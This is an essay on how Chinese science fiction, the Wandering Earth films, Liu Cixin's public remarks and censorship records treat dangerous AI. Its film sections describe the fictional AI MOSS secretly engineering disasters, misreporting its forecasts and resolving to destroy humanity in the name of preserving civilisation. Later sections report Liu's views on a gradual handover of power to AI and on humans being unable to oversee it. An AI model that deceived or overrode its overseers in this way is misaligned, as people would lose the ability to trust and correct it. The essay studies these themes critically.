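550W's reasoning is shown on a small scale when it interviews Liu Peiqiang for a post on the station. Liu wants the post because it would give his family places in the underground cities, but his wife is seriously ill and there aren't enough places for everyone. According to *Rating C+|The Wandering Earth II*, a viewer's review on Peliplat, Liu would give up his father-in-law's place so that his wife could look after their son, while 550W's best solution is to let the wife die and send the old man with the boy. The question is part of a stress test,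 and Liu loses his temper. The production notes of the first film say that Liu's wife died in 2059 and that her father took the boy underground the same year, which is the outcome 550W proposed.

The reviewer suggests putting "humanity" in the wife's place to see where the film is heading, and the mid-credits scene supports this reading. The computer, which now calls itself MOSS (550W turned upside down), confronts Tu's digital copy and explains that it was behind the major crises, including some that have not happened yet. In Peliplat's translation, it tells him, "The best way to continue human civilization is to destroy you." MOSS had learned from Yaya's copy, and it leaves open the possibility of keeping people in digital form under its rule. An earlier glimpse of the future shows an elderly Zhou Zhezhi, China's ambassador to the world government, during an uprising against MOSS.

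If MOSS is telling the truth, it caused the damage at Jupiter that it reported in the first film. Its forecast that the rescue would fail was therefore not neutral, and the farewell broadcast becomes rather sinister. The government's approval of the ark also matters much less, because no government approved the disaster that made the ark necessary. Gilmar planned for a machine that would act once the Earth was lost, but MOSS seems to have tried to cause that loss.

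That is rebellion by any normal standard, yet MOSS's stated purpose has hardly changed. In the first film it leaves so that human civilisation can continue, and in the second it wants to destroy people for the same reason, because it has taken the goal literally and decided that living humans are a danger to that goal. The two readings are therefore closer after 2023. MOSS rebels against everyone who might give it an order while still following the wording of the order, which is the same problem as with the power grid on a much larger scale.

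Gwo's team may have changed its mind between the films. The notes give MOSS a different origin, in Gilmar's secret group in 2038, and have it working on the station's design by 2044, fourteen years before 550W interviews Liu. In their account of the Jupiter crisis, no computer helps cause it. Viewers in 2019 who took MOSS for an obedient machine were therefore probably reading the film as its makers then meant it. The prequel has a more conventional villain, and perhaps a less troubling one, since a computer that plots disasters is easier to blame than a government that secretly planned to leave everyone behind.

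### Does MOSS create crises to unite people?

One Marxist interpretation of the prequel treats MOSS as something like a god. Marx used the term "species being" for the recognition that people work for one another and not for a god or a ruler. On this interpretation, humanity in the films has handed its collective work to a machine in the hope that something above everyone will settle the quarrels that might destroy it. MOSS has learned that people stop fighting only when an outside danger threatens them all, so it supplies such dangers, and even the dying Sun could be fake. The astronauts who die on the Moon believe they are dying for other people but are really serving the computer.

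The strongest support for this comes from a few seconds of a news broadcast. The announcer reports that over fourteen years the 550 series has built 5,321 engines, using automated construction and making its own decisions. That is more than half of the total. Full automation has replaced many industrial workers, and Zhou remarks gloomily that these machines will replace everyone sooner or later. A computer gradually takes charge of the planet's survival as it builds more engines, without anyone in the film voting for it, much as China comes to depend on Amando in Han Song's novel. The captions also support this, since they count down to disasters that no character could know about and MOSS might well be writing them.

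The idea that the crises are meant to unite people fits the films less well. The attack on the space elevator drives countries out of the engine project, and a successful engine test brings them back. The falling Moon does unite people. At Jupiter, however, MOSS tells the whole planet to stop work and go home, and people cooperate only because they ignore it. MOSS would be unlikely to say this if it wanted them to work together, unless it was testing them. The line about destroying humanity also fits poorly with the theory, since MOSS would have gone to great trouble to keep humanity alive.

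In the prequel, an astronaut asks his instructor whether the solar crisis is real, and gets the weak answer that there must be one or there would be nothing to fight about. But in the production notes, a Chinese astronomer first describes the danger in 1977, and telescopes confirm it in 2026. The first version of MOSS doesn't pass a test of human-like conversation until 2038, so MOSS would have had to reach back in time to fake the evidence. The prequel hints that MOSS may not experience time in order, so this isn't quite impossible, but the hint is weak support for such a large claim.

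Leigh Jenco, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, sees another kind of authority in the same film. *What can a science fiction blockbuster teach us about China's worldview?* argues that the film treats the right answer to the world's problems as already known to virtuous leaders, above all Zhou, and that everyone else, especially the Americans, just has to accept it. MOSS is just as certain that it knows best and just as impatient with debate. The films portray its answer and its lack of feeling as wrong, but not the idea of a master plan. That probably made MOSS an easier villain for a state film company than a computer whose defeat depended on people voting.

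### China Film's part

The state-owned China Film Group bought the rights to three works by Liu in 2012, announced the film in 2014 with an estimated cost of $50 million, and approached Gwo in 2015. He chose *The Wandering Earth* because the other two would have been harder to film. Gwo had wanted to direct science fiction since he saw *Terminator 2*, another story about a computer that turns on its makers. His team spent about eight months working out the film's world in detail, with advice from four scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

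Chinese investors had little interest in science fiction when the first Wandering Earth film was being made, and the production ran short of money in 2017. Beijing Culture, a film company, joined as a partner, and Wu Jing, who plays Liu Peiqiang, gave up his fee and invested his own money. La Peikang, then chairman of China Film's listed company, called the attempt to compete with foreign science fiction a gamble.

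By Jiang's figures, the two films grossed 8.73 billion yuan together. The first won the Golden Rooster, China's main film prize, for best picture. China Film produced the second with Gwo's company, and China submitted it for the Academy Award for best international film.

This history fits the sponsorship reading fairly well. A state company wanted a big Chinese science fiction film and bought a story about moving the planet, and the writers added the computer afterwards. Nothing suggests that China Film asked for a film about AI or objected to one. After 2019, though, it must have noticed MOSS, and it still paid for the prequel, which gave the computer a much larger part and much worse intentions.

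### The third film

The third film comes in two parts, and the first opens on 6 February 2027, Lunar New Year's Day. It was already in post-production in September, when China Film listed it among its own lead productions at a results meeting, according to Sina's *中国电影：《流浪地球3》（上部）计划于春节档登陆院线* (2026). Sina's *《流浪地球3》想看人数突破40万* (2026) reported that by early December more than 400,000 people had marked it as a film they wanted to see on one of the main ticketing apps. Sina's summary of the outline published by the film authority mentions the dying Sun, the engines and a younger generation that has to step forward, but not a computer.

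Gwo has said it is hard to stay ahead of real technology. He told the state broadcaster this summer that the script was still changing after two and a half years because Chinese technology was advancing too fast. On social media, he called the feeling "a kind of desperate pride". Jiang's article in the state-run Global Times cites reusable rockets, fusion reactors and a plan to deflect an asteroid as examples. It doesn't mention AI, though AI was surely the technology that had changed most since 2023. If the sponsorship reading is right, one would expect a state newspaper to leave AI out, but a single article is weak evidence.

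Wang Hongwei, the script adviser, has been more direct. He said in June that the team had followed the development of AI throughout, for the writing, the production methods and what they want the film to convey about AI's future. His remarks appear in Sina's *流浪地球3全程跟进AI技术发展* (2026), a post by the flagship programme of China's state film channel. The post's hashtag was about the crew's close attention to AI. By 2026, at least, the filmmakers could say openly that MOSS was about AI.

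## What Liu Cixin has said about AI

Liu Cixin, China's most famous science fiction writer, has discussed AI in public, under his own name, since at least 2017. His willingness to speak plainly about it suggests that the subject has not been too sensitive.

Liu has long accepted that AI may surpass humans, and he sometimes accepts that this would be dangerous, but he is far less sure that it would be bad. Many readers see him as a voice of warning. In his trilogy, civilisations destroy any neighbour that reveals itself, because none of them can be sure what another intends, and it is easy to assume that he feels the same dread about AI. People who assume this treat surpassing humans, endangering them and being bad as a single claim, though someone could expect AI to replace humanity and not mind very much.

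### Before ChatGPT

In *Liu Cixin, China's Sci-fi Master* (2015), an English-language interview in The World of Chinese, Liu said he hoped people would think more about "potential apocalypses" and complained that only science fiction writers discussed them. When the interviewer asked whether AI might inspire his stories, he answered only that every field of science was moving fast and that stories about it might no longer surprise readers. He did not name AI as a possible apocalypse.

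He spoke at greater length on 17 November 2017, in a livestream with Hao Jingfang on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Hao's book of AI stories and essays had come out that year. According to *听刘慈欣郝景芳畅想AI时代* (李, 2017), a report in the Chinese edition of the Global Times, Liu thought that the media had greatly exaggerated AI's near-term effects and that human-level AI was very far off. But he suspected that people were underestimating the long-term effects, and thought that a machine that matched or exceeded human intelligence might upend every part of society.

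Liu argued that such a machine is possible because creativity and emotional intelligence are activities of the brain, and the brain obeys the same natural laws as AI. AI should therefore eventually be able to do whatever a brain does. He concluded that in the distant future AI could copy nearly everything unique to humans. This is a good argument about what is possible, but it doesn't establish when, and Liu's sense of the timing was poor. In *The Dark Forest*, the second volume of his trilogy, people two centuries from now have perpetual-motion machines and synthetic food, but their AI cannot handle one person's finances.

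Hao asked about the fear that AI would make more than 90 percent of people useless. Liu replied that this fear assumes people must work in order to live, which is a rule of the present economic system, not of science. He agreed that inequality might grow, but said the poorest might live as well as rich people do now. He said society could adapt by changing its political and economic structure. He didn't suggest that the machines might be dangerous. A state newspaper printed his remarks, though changing the political structure is arguably a more sensitive subject in a one-party state than intelligent machines.

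Liu has also written essays on AI, including "Technological Singularity" and "Awaiting the Coming of AI", both of which appear in *Взгляд со звезд* (2024), a Russian collection of his non-fiction.

Liu described a darker future in 2019, when Plotz interviewed him at Brandeis University in the United States for a podcast and the magazine Public Books (*To Reach the Pure Realm of the Imaginary*). In the future Liu described, the forests have grown back and nobody is in sight, because ten billion people live inside a supercomputer in a cave. They are all happy, and he called their happiness "horrible". People have stopped looking outward because virtual reality, AI and the internet satisfy almost every human desire, not because a machine forced them into the computer. Liu told Plotz that a future without interstellar travel is a bad one, however prosperous it is.

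He also said that imagination might be the only ability in which humans can surpass AI. This is hard to reconcile with what he had told the Zhihu audience about creativity two years earlier, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one of these remarks.

Asked in the interview whether science fiction is a form of realism, Liu said that he had no interest in using it to criticise reality or write allegories about it. Asked later whether his books carried a message, he said that any message was something he noticed afterwards or that critics had found. He therefore doesn't confirm the shelter reading here, but his denial doesn't prove much, because an author who used stories as cover might say the same thing.

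During the COVID-19 pandemic, Liu finally described AI as a possible crisis in an interview with Okuma Yuichiro. NewPages' *At Chinese Literature Today* reproduces part of the interview, which appeared in translation in an American journal. Liu wanted people to anticipate crises such as a breakthrough "that makes AI smarter than humans" or medicine that lets people live forever. He complained that no person or country was really thinking these problems through and that only science fiction sometimes did.

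This was an exaggeration, since researchers in several countries had worked on the risks of advanced AI for years. Liu's claim also comes close to the idea that fiction had a special role in discussing AI, but his reason fits the indifference reading better than the shelter reading. He thought everyone else was neglecting the subject, including people in countries where nobody would have censored them, and he didn't suggest that anyone had forbidden it.

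### From ChatGPT to 2025

Liu sounded calmer once ordinary people could use a capable chatbot. On 31 May 2023 he appeared in a livestream with Yu Minhong, the founder of the education company New Oriental. Qu reported in *Chinese science-fiction writer Liu Cixin, author of The Three-Body Problem, uses ChatGPT* that Liu had used ChatGPT to help write a speech because he was short of time. Liu expected it to replace some human work but not to lead to "AI-ruled humans like what happens in science fiction".

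Liu was talking about ChatGPT, which in 2023 could draft a speech and do little more. His remark is not a rejection of AI risk, because it is compatible with thinking that a much better system could end up ruling people.

Liu discussed more capable AI systems in April 2024, when the Global Times interviewed him around the time of the China Science Fiction Convention in Beijing. In the English version, *Chinese sci-fi literature leader Liu Cixin ponders humanity’s future with AI* (2024), he expected AI to take over work in many fields in the short term. He said that in the long term it might approach or surpass human intelligence, with profound effects on how people live, organise society and understand the world. He hoped to write about this but thought AI might replace him first.

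The Chinese version is a little starker. In it, Liu adds that the effects may even be "disruptive". He is a firm optimist about humanity in both versions, but the English one mentions only "challenges and pitfalls", while in the Chinese he calls himself a rational optimist who knows that people must keep choosing correctly to avoid the decline or even the destruction of civilisation.

Liu names two conditions for a bright future: science and technology must keep advancing, and people must not let a comfortable life on Earth stop them from exploring space. In that context, his mention of destruction is probably not a warning about AI, though it sounds like one. His fear in 2024 was therefore much the same as at Brandeis, and he saw more technology as part of the solution.

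His other remarks from this period are mostly about writing. In December 2024 he told a science fiction forum in Beijing by video that AI might write well within five to ten years. China Daily's *Authors say AI has uncertain future in writing* (2025) quotes him as saying that authors like him may be the last "whose writing is undoubtedly done by humans". In September 2025 he discussed AI's influence on humanity in a video interview, which China Daily announced in *Written in the stars* (2025).

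### "A road of no return"

Liu's plainest statement about losing control of AI came on 28 March 2026, at a public discussion during that year's China Science Fiction Convention. The China Research Institute for Science Popularization, a state body, hosted the discussion, and the Chinese journal *Science Writing Review* published it. Mi Lei, a venture capitalist, asked whether people who hand their thinking over to AI are evolving or degenerating.

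Liu answered that people would first give AI repetitive and unimportant tasks, along with a little power. AI would then gradually take over more important decisions until it ran most of society. He called this a road of no return. If people later wanted their power back, AI might well return it, but they would probably be unwilling to take it, and unable to use it if they did. By then, he said, the world would no longer be under human control and civilisation would have a different main character, and it would hardly matter whether anyone called that evolution.

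This is the gradual handover that Han Song imagined in *Red Star Over America*. It doesn't quite meet the strict definition of loss of control, since Liu's AI does nothing against people's wishes and might give the power back. But the handover is dangerous even while the AI behaves well, because people who can no longer run their own society couldn't stop the AI if it began to act against them.

In the same discussion, Mi suggested that humans would merge with machines and go on evolving together. Liu replied that people might just be telling themselves this for comfort. He repeated a comparison of AI to an express train that doesn't stop. AI would pass humans in an instant and pull away ever faster, he said, so adding a few human minds to it would make little difference. He also thought the brain implants needed for such a merger were still largely science fiction, because scientists know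 so little about how the brain works.

Liu was less definite about whether this would be bad. He saw two possible outcomes and said it was hard to tell which was the dangerous one. Society might fail to adjust to AI and face unrest like that of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines during the Industrial Revolution. Or it might rebuild its economy so that only a few people needed to work, and everyone else might sink into comfort.

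Others at the event also spoke freely. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the security software company 360, predicted that AI would produce more code than people could read, and that people would leave all the code to AI and might then lose control of software altogether. The astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan disagreed and didn't think AI would threaten humanity. By 2026, people in China could debate loss of control directly, rather than through fiction, at a state institute's public event.

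### The People's Daily interview

Liu's best-known remarks on AI appeared on 10 October 2026 in the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Chen Yuanyuan had interviewed him at the Galaxy Awards, China's main science fiction prizes, twenty years after a magazine began serializing *The Three-Body Problem*. The full Chinese text, Chen's *《三体》发表20年，人民日报对话刘慈欣* (2026), has eleven questions, three about AI.

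Asked about AI, Liu said that people usually worry about whether it will replace or conquer them, but that he, unusually, loved it. He said that human intelligence and strength are limited because people evolved to survive in the wild and not in space, and that with their present abilities they will never spread beyond the Earth into the universe. In his view, AI can break through those limits, so humanity's greatest ambitions may depend on it. He said that AI points to the future of Earth's civilisation, a future that may not belong to humans but would still have meaning.

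This is the clearest sign that Liu thinks AI could be dangerous without being bad. An AI safety researcher who expected a future without humans would call it a catastrophe. Liu seems to care more about whether a civilisation that began on Earth reaches the stars, and he would apparently accept machines as its heirs. Oddly, this puts him closer to MOSS than to the astronaut who destroys it, since MOSS also puts civilisation ahead of the people now living. But later in the interview Liu says that "human arrival" on other worlds has a unique meaning and that he hopes people will go in person rather than send robots. He would prefer a future that includes humans, though he can see a point in one without them.

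Liu was then asked how to prepare for the singularity, which he defined as the moment when AI rapidly surpasses human intelligence and changes society beyond imagining. He thought this picture might be too simple. Even if AI advanced that fast, he said, people would still have many options and could guard against the harm. He thought it more likely that "we can't beat it, but we can join it," with people merging with AI through technologies such as brain implants.

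Merging is the only card Liu names, and in March he had dismissed the idea that it could be a comfort. He may have changed his mind by October, or he may have been responding to the person in front of him. In March he was disagreeing with an enthusiastic investor, while Chen's question about how to cope invited a hopeful answer. Either way, his confidence in October is hard to rely on.

The darkest passage comes much later, in an answer about extraterrestrials. Chen had asked about new international guidelines against replying to alien signals without permission. Liu compared the rule to telling children not to open the door to strangers. He then said that AI is a philosophical "other", as aliens are in the universe. If AI crosses the singularity while humans remain at their present level, he said, AI will have become the alien, and humans will first have to deal with the question of survival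 it raises.

This passage is consistent with the hopeful one because its warning depends on humans staying at their present level, and people who had merged with AI would no longer be at that level. Liu is saying that AI would put human survival in question if it left people behind. He expects people to keep up, although in March he had doubted that they could.

The interview reads differently in Chinese and English. 中国军网, the Chinese military's news site, reprinted the full Chinese text the same day as *《三体》发表20年*, including the passage about the alien. Two days later the Global Times, a sister paper of the People's Daily, reported the remarks in English in *AI points to the future of Earth’s civilization* (Chen Xi, 2026). There, the comparison with aliens directly follows the answer about the singularity, although three other questions separated them in the interview. The wording is fair,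 but the new order makes it look as if Liu had qualified his optimism at once.

The People's Daily published its own English version on 22 October. People's Daily Online's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (2026) includes four of the eleven questions. It omits the question about aliens, which contained the remark about survival, and questions about film adaptations and the future of the humanities. It keeps the line that the future "may not belong to humans", which many would find more alarming than the omitted remark. The translation is loose in places. For example, Liu complains in Chinese that astronauts have not travelled as far since the Moon landings, while in English he says that space feels increasingly within reach. The paper's Arabic edition used the line about joining AI if people can't beat it for its headline.

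### A voice of warning?

Liu discussed AI again in an interview with Shipindao, an independent Chinese video channel. 凤凰网's *刘慈欣谈AI* (2026), an article by a venture capital firm on the Phoenix news site, summarises the interview and mixes his views with the firm's own. He again said that he loved AI and wasn't worried about it replacing or controlling people. But he also said that AI might help to create the next generation of AI, so that its intelligence would grow very quickly. He had expected other approaches, such as programs that reason by explicit rules or improve through a kind of natural selection, to succeed before systems trained on huge amounts of data. If one of those approaches now made a breakthrough and someone combined it with current models, the result could be far more intelligent than anyone expected.

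He also doubted that people could understand such a system. An ant on a table can't judge a human's intelligence because the gap is too wide, and humans might be in the ant's position. This is a serious problem for supervising advanced AI. It also weakens Liu's own assurance that people have cards to play, since they would need to know when to play them.

Some of Liu's warnings about AI are close to those of AI safety researchers, but in these interviews he has not drawn their usual conclusion that development should slow down. In 2024 he wanted technology to keep advancing. The future he describes with real horror is the one in which people are safe and happy and never leave home, so "voice of warning" fits him better on space travel than on AI.

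### What state media can show

Much of this comes from state newspapers, where reporters choose the questions and editors choose what to print. Liu also knows who will read his answers. An optimistic remark in the People's Daily is therefore weak evidence of what he privately believes, and the absence of a remark is even weaker evidence.

Liu's statements to different audiences offer slight evidence that he hasn't held back his darker views at home. He made his starkest statement about control to a Chinese audience in Beijing's official science fiction world, not in a foreign interview. He has described the trap of comfort both at Brandeis and in China. He also told an independent channel and the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, that he loves AI, so the newspaper probably didn't supply the phrase. The comparison is imperfect, because a writer who lives in China has to expect that people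 there will read what he tells foreigners.

The interviews are much better evidence of what editors would print. In October 2026 the Party's own newspaper printed a statement by Liu, a famous author, in plain Chinese, that AI could put human survival in question. That counts against the shelter reading for 2026, but it can't show what an editor would have done in 2000 or 2010, and Liu's 2017 remarks were about upheaval rather than danger.

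His fiction doesn't fill that gap as the shelter reading predicts. If he had needed stories to say what he couldn't say outright, they should be more alarming about AI than his interviews. *China 2185* is more alarming, but no publisher issued it, and Mao's presence in it is a likelier reason for that than the software. In the trilogy that made him famous, human-built AI is too limited to manage someone's money.

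## What censors and film officials approved, changed and refused

The most serious attack on Chinese science fiction since Mao's death came in the autumn of 1983, before Liu Cixin's career began. It left an unusually full record of what officials and critics disliked about the genre. The main attacks don't mention stories about runaway machines, as they probably would have if such stories were politically dangerous. A year earlier, however, critics had objected to something close, a story in which science leads to a frightening future.

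### The campaign against "spiritual pollution"

The genre had only just recovered from the Cultural Revolution, which had wiped it out. It came back in 1978, when the new leadership wanted people to be enthusiastic about science. Huss (2000), in *Hesitant Journey to the West*, puts the output of the next five years at more than 800 stories. Much of it was lowbrow entertainment. Kunze, in *Displaced Fantasy*, describes stories about mind-reading gadgets that catch foreign spies, and about friendly aliens whose robots do the chores. Kunze finds an "unshakeable faith in the machine" in the gadget stories, so critics had few stories about runaway machines to object to.

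Critics had complained about the genre in newspapers since 1979, at first mostly because they thought it taught bad science. One objected that a robot in a children's book about the city of the future worked as a domestic servant when it should have been exploring science, which is nearly the opposite of fearing that it might escape human control. Writers could reply publicly in these years. When a critic attacked Ye Yonglie, one of the most popular authors of the period, twelve writers published a joint letter defending him, according to *1980年代前期中國科幻小說的轉型* (詹, 2014).

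The campaign ended that debate in October 1983. The campaign itself grew out of a quarrel among senior Party officials over a speech that Zhou Yang, a veteran cultural official, had given in March for the centenary of Marx's death. The Party's propaganda leaders objected to his remarks on humanism and alienation. *The government tries to close the door on Western influence*, a Time report from the campaign's early weeks, called "spiritual pollution" a deliberately vague term for everything from erotica to existentialism.

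Kunze has collected the charges that the big newspapers made against science fiction in November. Guangming Daily accused some works of spreading superstition and belief in God, dwelling on murder and sex, and showing discontent with socialism and the Party. The People's Daily complained that certain stories discussed social and political problems instead of teaching correct science. Wenhui Daily, a Shanghai paper, added escapism and an obsession with profit. The only charge about dangerous technology came from the People's Daily, which expressed alarm at stories in which criminals and unscrupulous scientists abused science, but the danger in those stories comes from bad people whose tools obey them.

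At one of the meetings on pollution in popular science, the engineer Mao Yisheng accused science fiction writers of promoting "socialist alienation". Marxists use the word *alienation* for what happens when something people have made gains power over them, and "socialist alienation" is the idea that this can happen under socialism too. A machine that rules its makers is a literal case of alienation, so the accusation might have given censors another reason to object to stories about runaway machines. But neither Mao Yisheng nor the other speakers mention machines in the remarks that 詹 quotes.

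The genre still collapsed. Ye turned to biography, and others stopped writing. By 1986 only one science fiction magazine was left in the country, the Chengdu monthly that later became *Science Fiction World*. Other events besides the campaign also contributed. Zheng Wenguang, another leading author, had stopped writing after a stroke in April 1983. In December 1984 the State Council told magazines to cover their own costs, and several that the campaign had already weakened closed.

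尉, a researcher at Chongqing University, found that the surviving magazine's fiction from 1984 to 1990 dealt more with the social problems of modernisation than stories from the start of the boom had, so its fiction did not become especially cautious.

### Objections to a frightening future

Ye's critics in 1982 were more specific than the campaigners of 1983. He had written a sequel to an American book about human cloning, in which a ruthless egoist has himself cloned. The clone grows up just as selfish and murders him for money. Ye said he was exposing the selfishness of capitalist society, a theme that should have been politically safe.

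Several critics attacked the story in *China Youth Daily* anyway. One asked where humanity's bright future would be if science were really so frightening. Another argued that scientific imagination is always positive and helps society advance. A third accused Ye of abandoning Marxism as well as science. 詹 explains that the leadership's programme depended on modern science, so belief in scientific progress had become a test of a person's politics. Stories that questioned progress were rare, and critics hardly noticed them.

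A story about a computer that destroyed its makers would surely have upset the same critics. So the indifference reading looks doubtful for the early 1980s, when any future in which science went badly wrong could get an author into trouble. This doesn't support the shelter reading much, because the critics were attacking fiction, so writing it would have given no cover to an author who wanted to warn about technology.

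The objection did not last. In 1991 a children's publisher in Sichuan brought out a book with Ye's clone story as its title piece. Two years later *Science Fiction World* printed an American story about how people suffer after the ozone layer is lost. The magazine's editor, Yang Xiao, told a conference that China's environmental protection office had reprinted the story and distributed it in Beijing in 1995. By then officials were willing to use science fiction to frighten the public, at least when it supported an existing policy.

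### Wei Yahua's obedient wife

Wei Yahua's case is the closest the record comes to criticism of a story about AI. In his two stories from 1981 and 1982, which English readers know in a combined version as "Conjugal Happiness in the Arms of Morpheus", a scientist marries a robot. As the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wei Yahua* summarises them, the stories are set in a China with so many people that most men have to settle for an artificial wife. The scientist chooses Lili, the submissive "traditional Chinese model", who follows his orders so literally that she destroys his priceless research papers.

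Like the AI in charge of a power grid, Lili never rebels, and her obedience causes the damage. Wei presented the first story as a lesson about flaws in the Laws of Robotics, Asimov's rules requiring his fictional robots to protect and obey people.

In the sequel, the scientist loses control of Lili by ordering her to educate herself. She obeys, reads the history of feminism, decides that her husband is a boor and asks for a divorce. Much of the story takes place in court, where the couple's arguments about her programming draw more on China's new marriage law than on science fiction.

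The first of Wei's two stories appeared in *Beijing Literature*, a mainstream magazine, and won the magazine's prize. In 1982, a year before the campaign, critics singled out both stories as a subversive attack on Chinese society. They objected to the social criticism rather than to the robot. Their reading was reasonable. Wei was making fun of a man who wants a wife without opinions and then finds a robot's perfect obedience useless, and readers who had just lived through the Cultural Revolution may have thought of more than marriage.

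Wei later left science fiction for realist fiction. His robot stories had fallen out of favour, but in 1999 a children's publisher in Fujian issued a collection named after one of them.

### What stayed out of print

Two of Liu Cixin's novels later ran into political trouble, and both contain some kind of dangerous computer. Mao's appearance in *China 2185* is the obvious reason it has never been published as a book, but the software that takes over the country's network might also have been a problem.

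A story in *Science Fiction World* makes that unlikely. In Chen Lan's "Games of Cats and Mice", which Huss summarises, computer life-forms evolve faster than humans because they can rewrite their own genetic code. They take control of the network, then turn their attention to the world outside it. The story contains the most alarming part of Liu's plot, but not Mao. The magazine printed it in September 1997, when it was selling more than 250,000 copies a month. The comparison isn't perfect, since a short story in 1997 was easier to publish than a novel finished just before the Tiananmen crackdown. Still, within a decade of the novel's completion, a magazine was evidently able to print a story about software that overpowers humanity.

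The changes to the printed edition of *The Three-Body Problem* concerned the Red Guards and Mao. The sophons, the novel's dangerous computers, stayed in, which suggests that dangerous computers did not worry its editors.

Stories without AI also ran into trouble. In 1985 Ye Yonglie wrote a story in which Chinese scientists find a cure for AIDS in the deserts of Xinjiang and save the world. The Health Department intervened after a publisher had accepted it. Censors' reasons are rarely on record, but in this case, Huss recounts, the department argued that the absence of AIDS in China proved the superiority of socialism, and that the story would make readers think the disease had arrived. The department stopped the story, even though it flattered Chinese science, because it implied that something was wrong in present-day China.

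Two novels banned on the mainland are about the Chinese state, and neither plot depends on AI. In *Yellow Peril*, published under a pseudonym in about 1990, China's leader dies and the country falls into civil war and nuclear war with Taiwan. The novel came out in Taiwan and Canada and circulated underground on the mainland. The other is Chan Koonchung's *The Fat Years* (2009), which *A Topology of Hope* (Song, 2021) discusses as dystopian fiction.

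In 2011 the broadcasting regulator objected to one of the genre's standard themes by name, issuing what became known as a ban on time travel. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *China* traces the ban to a novel about a journey back to ancient China. Time travel lets characters change history, which matters a great deal to the Party. The encyclopedia records no similar order about robots or computers, which suggests that officials did not consider rogue AI a comparable problem.

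The same encyclopedia warns foreign readers against a "romance of dissidence", the assumption that a Chinese work deserves attention only if it has annoyed somebody in power. The warning is useful for anyone drawn to the shelter reading. The works that got into trouble usually gave officials a much plainer reason to object than a story about a machine overthrowing its makers, though such a story looks subversive from abroad.

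### Films in trouble

The same is true of films from the years around *The Wandering Earth*. In February 2019, the month it opened, Zhang Yimou's *One Second*, about an escaped political prisoner during the Cultural Revolution, dropped out of the Berlin film festival for "technical reasons". ChinaFile reports that members of the censorship committee privately thought it was Zhang's best film, but considered its violence and trauma awkward in the year of the People's Republic's seventieth anniversary.

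That summer the Shanghai film festival withdrew *The Eight Hundred*, an $80 million war epic, from its opening night, again for technical reasons. Leftists had complained that it glorified Nationalist soldiers instead of Communist ones. The film's producer lost about $46 million in the first half of the year. Another war film, *Youth*, missed its release date in 2017 because officials feared it would encourage protests by veterans during a Party congress.

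A famous director and a large budget clearly did not protect a film, so money alone doesn't explain why *The Wandering Earth* passed. All three delayed films deal with real Chinese history, which *The Wandering Earth* avoids by being set in the future. Officials also found something to like in its script. Silk reports that Wang Xiaohui, then head of the film authority, praised the "non-utilitarian, cosmopolitan and cooperative spirit" that the film shows in the Chinese people. Wang's remark is about the rescuers, and an official who cared about them could easily have seen the computer as an obstacle for them to overcome.

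### The 2020 film guidelines

In August 2020 the film authority and the China Association for Science and Technology, the national organisation for scientists, issued *Several Opinions on Promoting the Development of Science Fiction Films*. The document contains ten measures and describes the genre as a significant area of growth for the film industry, according to Xinhua's *China to further promote development of sci-fi films* (2020).

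The top priority in the requirements is to "thoroughly study and implement Xi Jinping Thought", according to a translation from the trade paper Variety quoted by Boing Boing (2020). Films should display Chinese values, continue Chinese aesthetic traditions and draw on the country's present-day innovation. They should also spread scientific ideas and promote the spirit of scientists. Cartoon Brew, an animation news site, took this to mean that science fiction is a good way to promote Party ideology.

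In Guangming Daily, Zhang Wei (2020), a senior member of a national film critics' association, described the authorities' practical measures to support science fiction film. The authorities wanted more scripts, so they called for science fiction categories in existing screenwriting competitions and encouraged studios to adapt novels, animation and games. Effects companies were to develop their own core software. The industry would get tax relief, loans and help with training, and schools would recommend suitable films to their pupils. A permanent office would put filmmakers in touch with scientists, who could advise on scripts.

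KrASIA's *China’s authorities have new ideas for science fiction films with Chinese characteristics* predicted that the greatest impact would be on visual effects. That makes sense, because a government can subsidise software far more easily than it can produce a good script. But the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction predicted that oversight by more than a dozen organisations would probably hinder new ideas.

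The passages that Zhang, Xinhua and the encyclopedia quote from the guidelines don't mention dangerous technology, either as a subject to avoid or to encourage. An official could have used the demand to promote the spirit of scientists against a gloomy film, much as critics in 1982 used their faith in progress against Ye's clone. But the prequel to *The Wandering Earth*, with its openly hostile MOSS, went into production the year after the guidelines appeared and still got its licence, so officials did not take the call to spread scientific ideas as ruling out a murderous computer.

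Zhang's article, which gives reasons for promoting the genre, supports the sponsorship reading. He connects the policy with China's technological rivalry with the United States and hopes that films will inspire young people to become scientists. He praises *The Wandering Earth* for its attachment to home and its collective spirit, but doesn't mention MOSS, the film's AI.

Official promotion may also have given filmmakers some protection. The encyclopedia suggests that the guidelines could be read as an argument that science fiction is useful to society, made in time to prevent another backlash like the one in 1983. If so, the protection came from the state's endorsement of the genre, rather than from using fiction to hide a forbidden subject.

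By 2026, a story about AI was ordinary enough to be included in an official programme. That year's China Science Fiction Convention in Beijing offered free screenings of six films, and Beijing Municipal Government (2026) advertised the first, *Mutant*, as "Delving into the future of AI".

### Imported machines and plain warnings

Chinese audiences had also seen menacing machines in foreign films. During the boom that ended in 1983, China showed *Futureworld*, a 1976 American film about a theme park that uses robots and secretly replaces important visitors with copies. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts it and *Astro Boy*, a Japanese cartoon about a kind robot, among the few foreign works that helped the genre in those years.

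In the 2020 article, Zhang includes *The Matrix*, in which machines have conquered humanity and keep people in a simulated world, in a short list of science fiction films that have won Academy Awards. He regrets that China's own main film prizes had so rarely gone to the genre. Zhang, a critic writing in a Party newspaper, evidently saw no harm in citing such a film as a success.

Foreign films are an imperfect comparison, because officials could regard the disasters in them as other countries' problems. Chinese authors had used this excuse themselves. In a 1980 story that Kunze describes, a professor invents a mind-reading computer that reveals a world full of lies, and the author played it safe by placing him in "a certain developed country". MOSS serves a world government in which China plays a leading part, so officials couldn't dismiss it as a foreign problem, and their approval of it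 is stronger evidence than their approval of any foreign film.

Warnings given outside fiction are a better test of the shelter reading. At a 1997 international science fiction conference in Beijing, partly funded by the government, the novelist Wang Jinkang devoted his whole talk to cloning and was as interested in its risks as in its possibilities. Another author, Xing He, spoke about transferring the information in people's brains into computers. He told the audience not to feel sorry about losing their bodies, because humanity would gain "nothing less than new life". He spoke under his own name at an official event, and was cheerful about the end of the human species in its present form.

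Neither speaker warned that an AI might escape human control, but Hao Jingfang came much closer to saying so in her 2017 essays, two years before the film *The Wandering Earth* was released.

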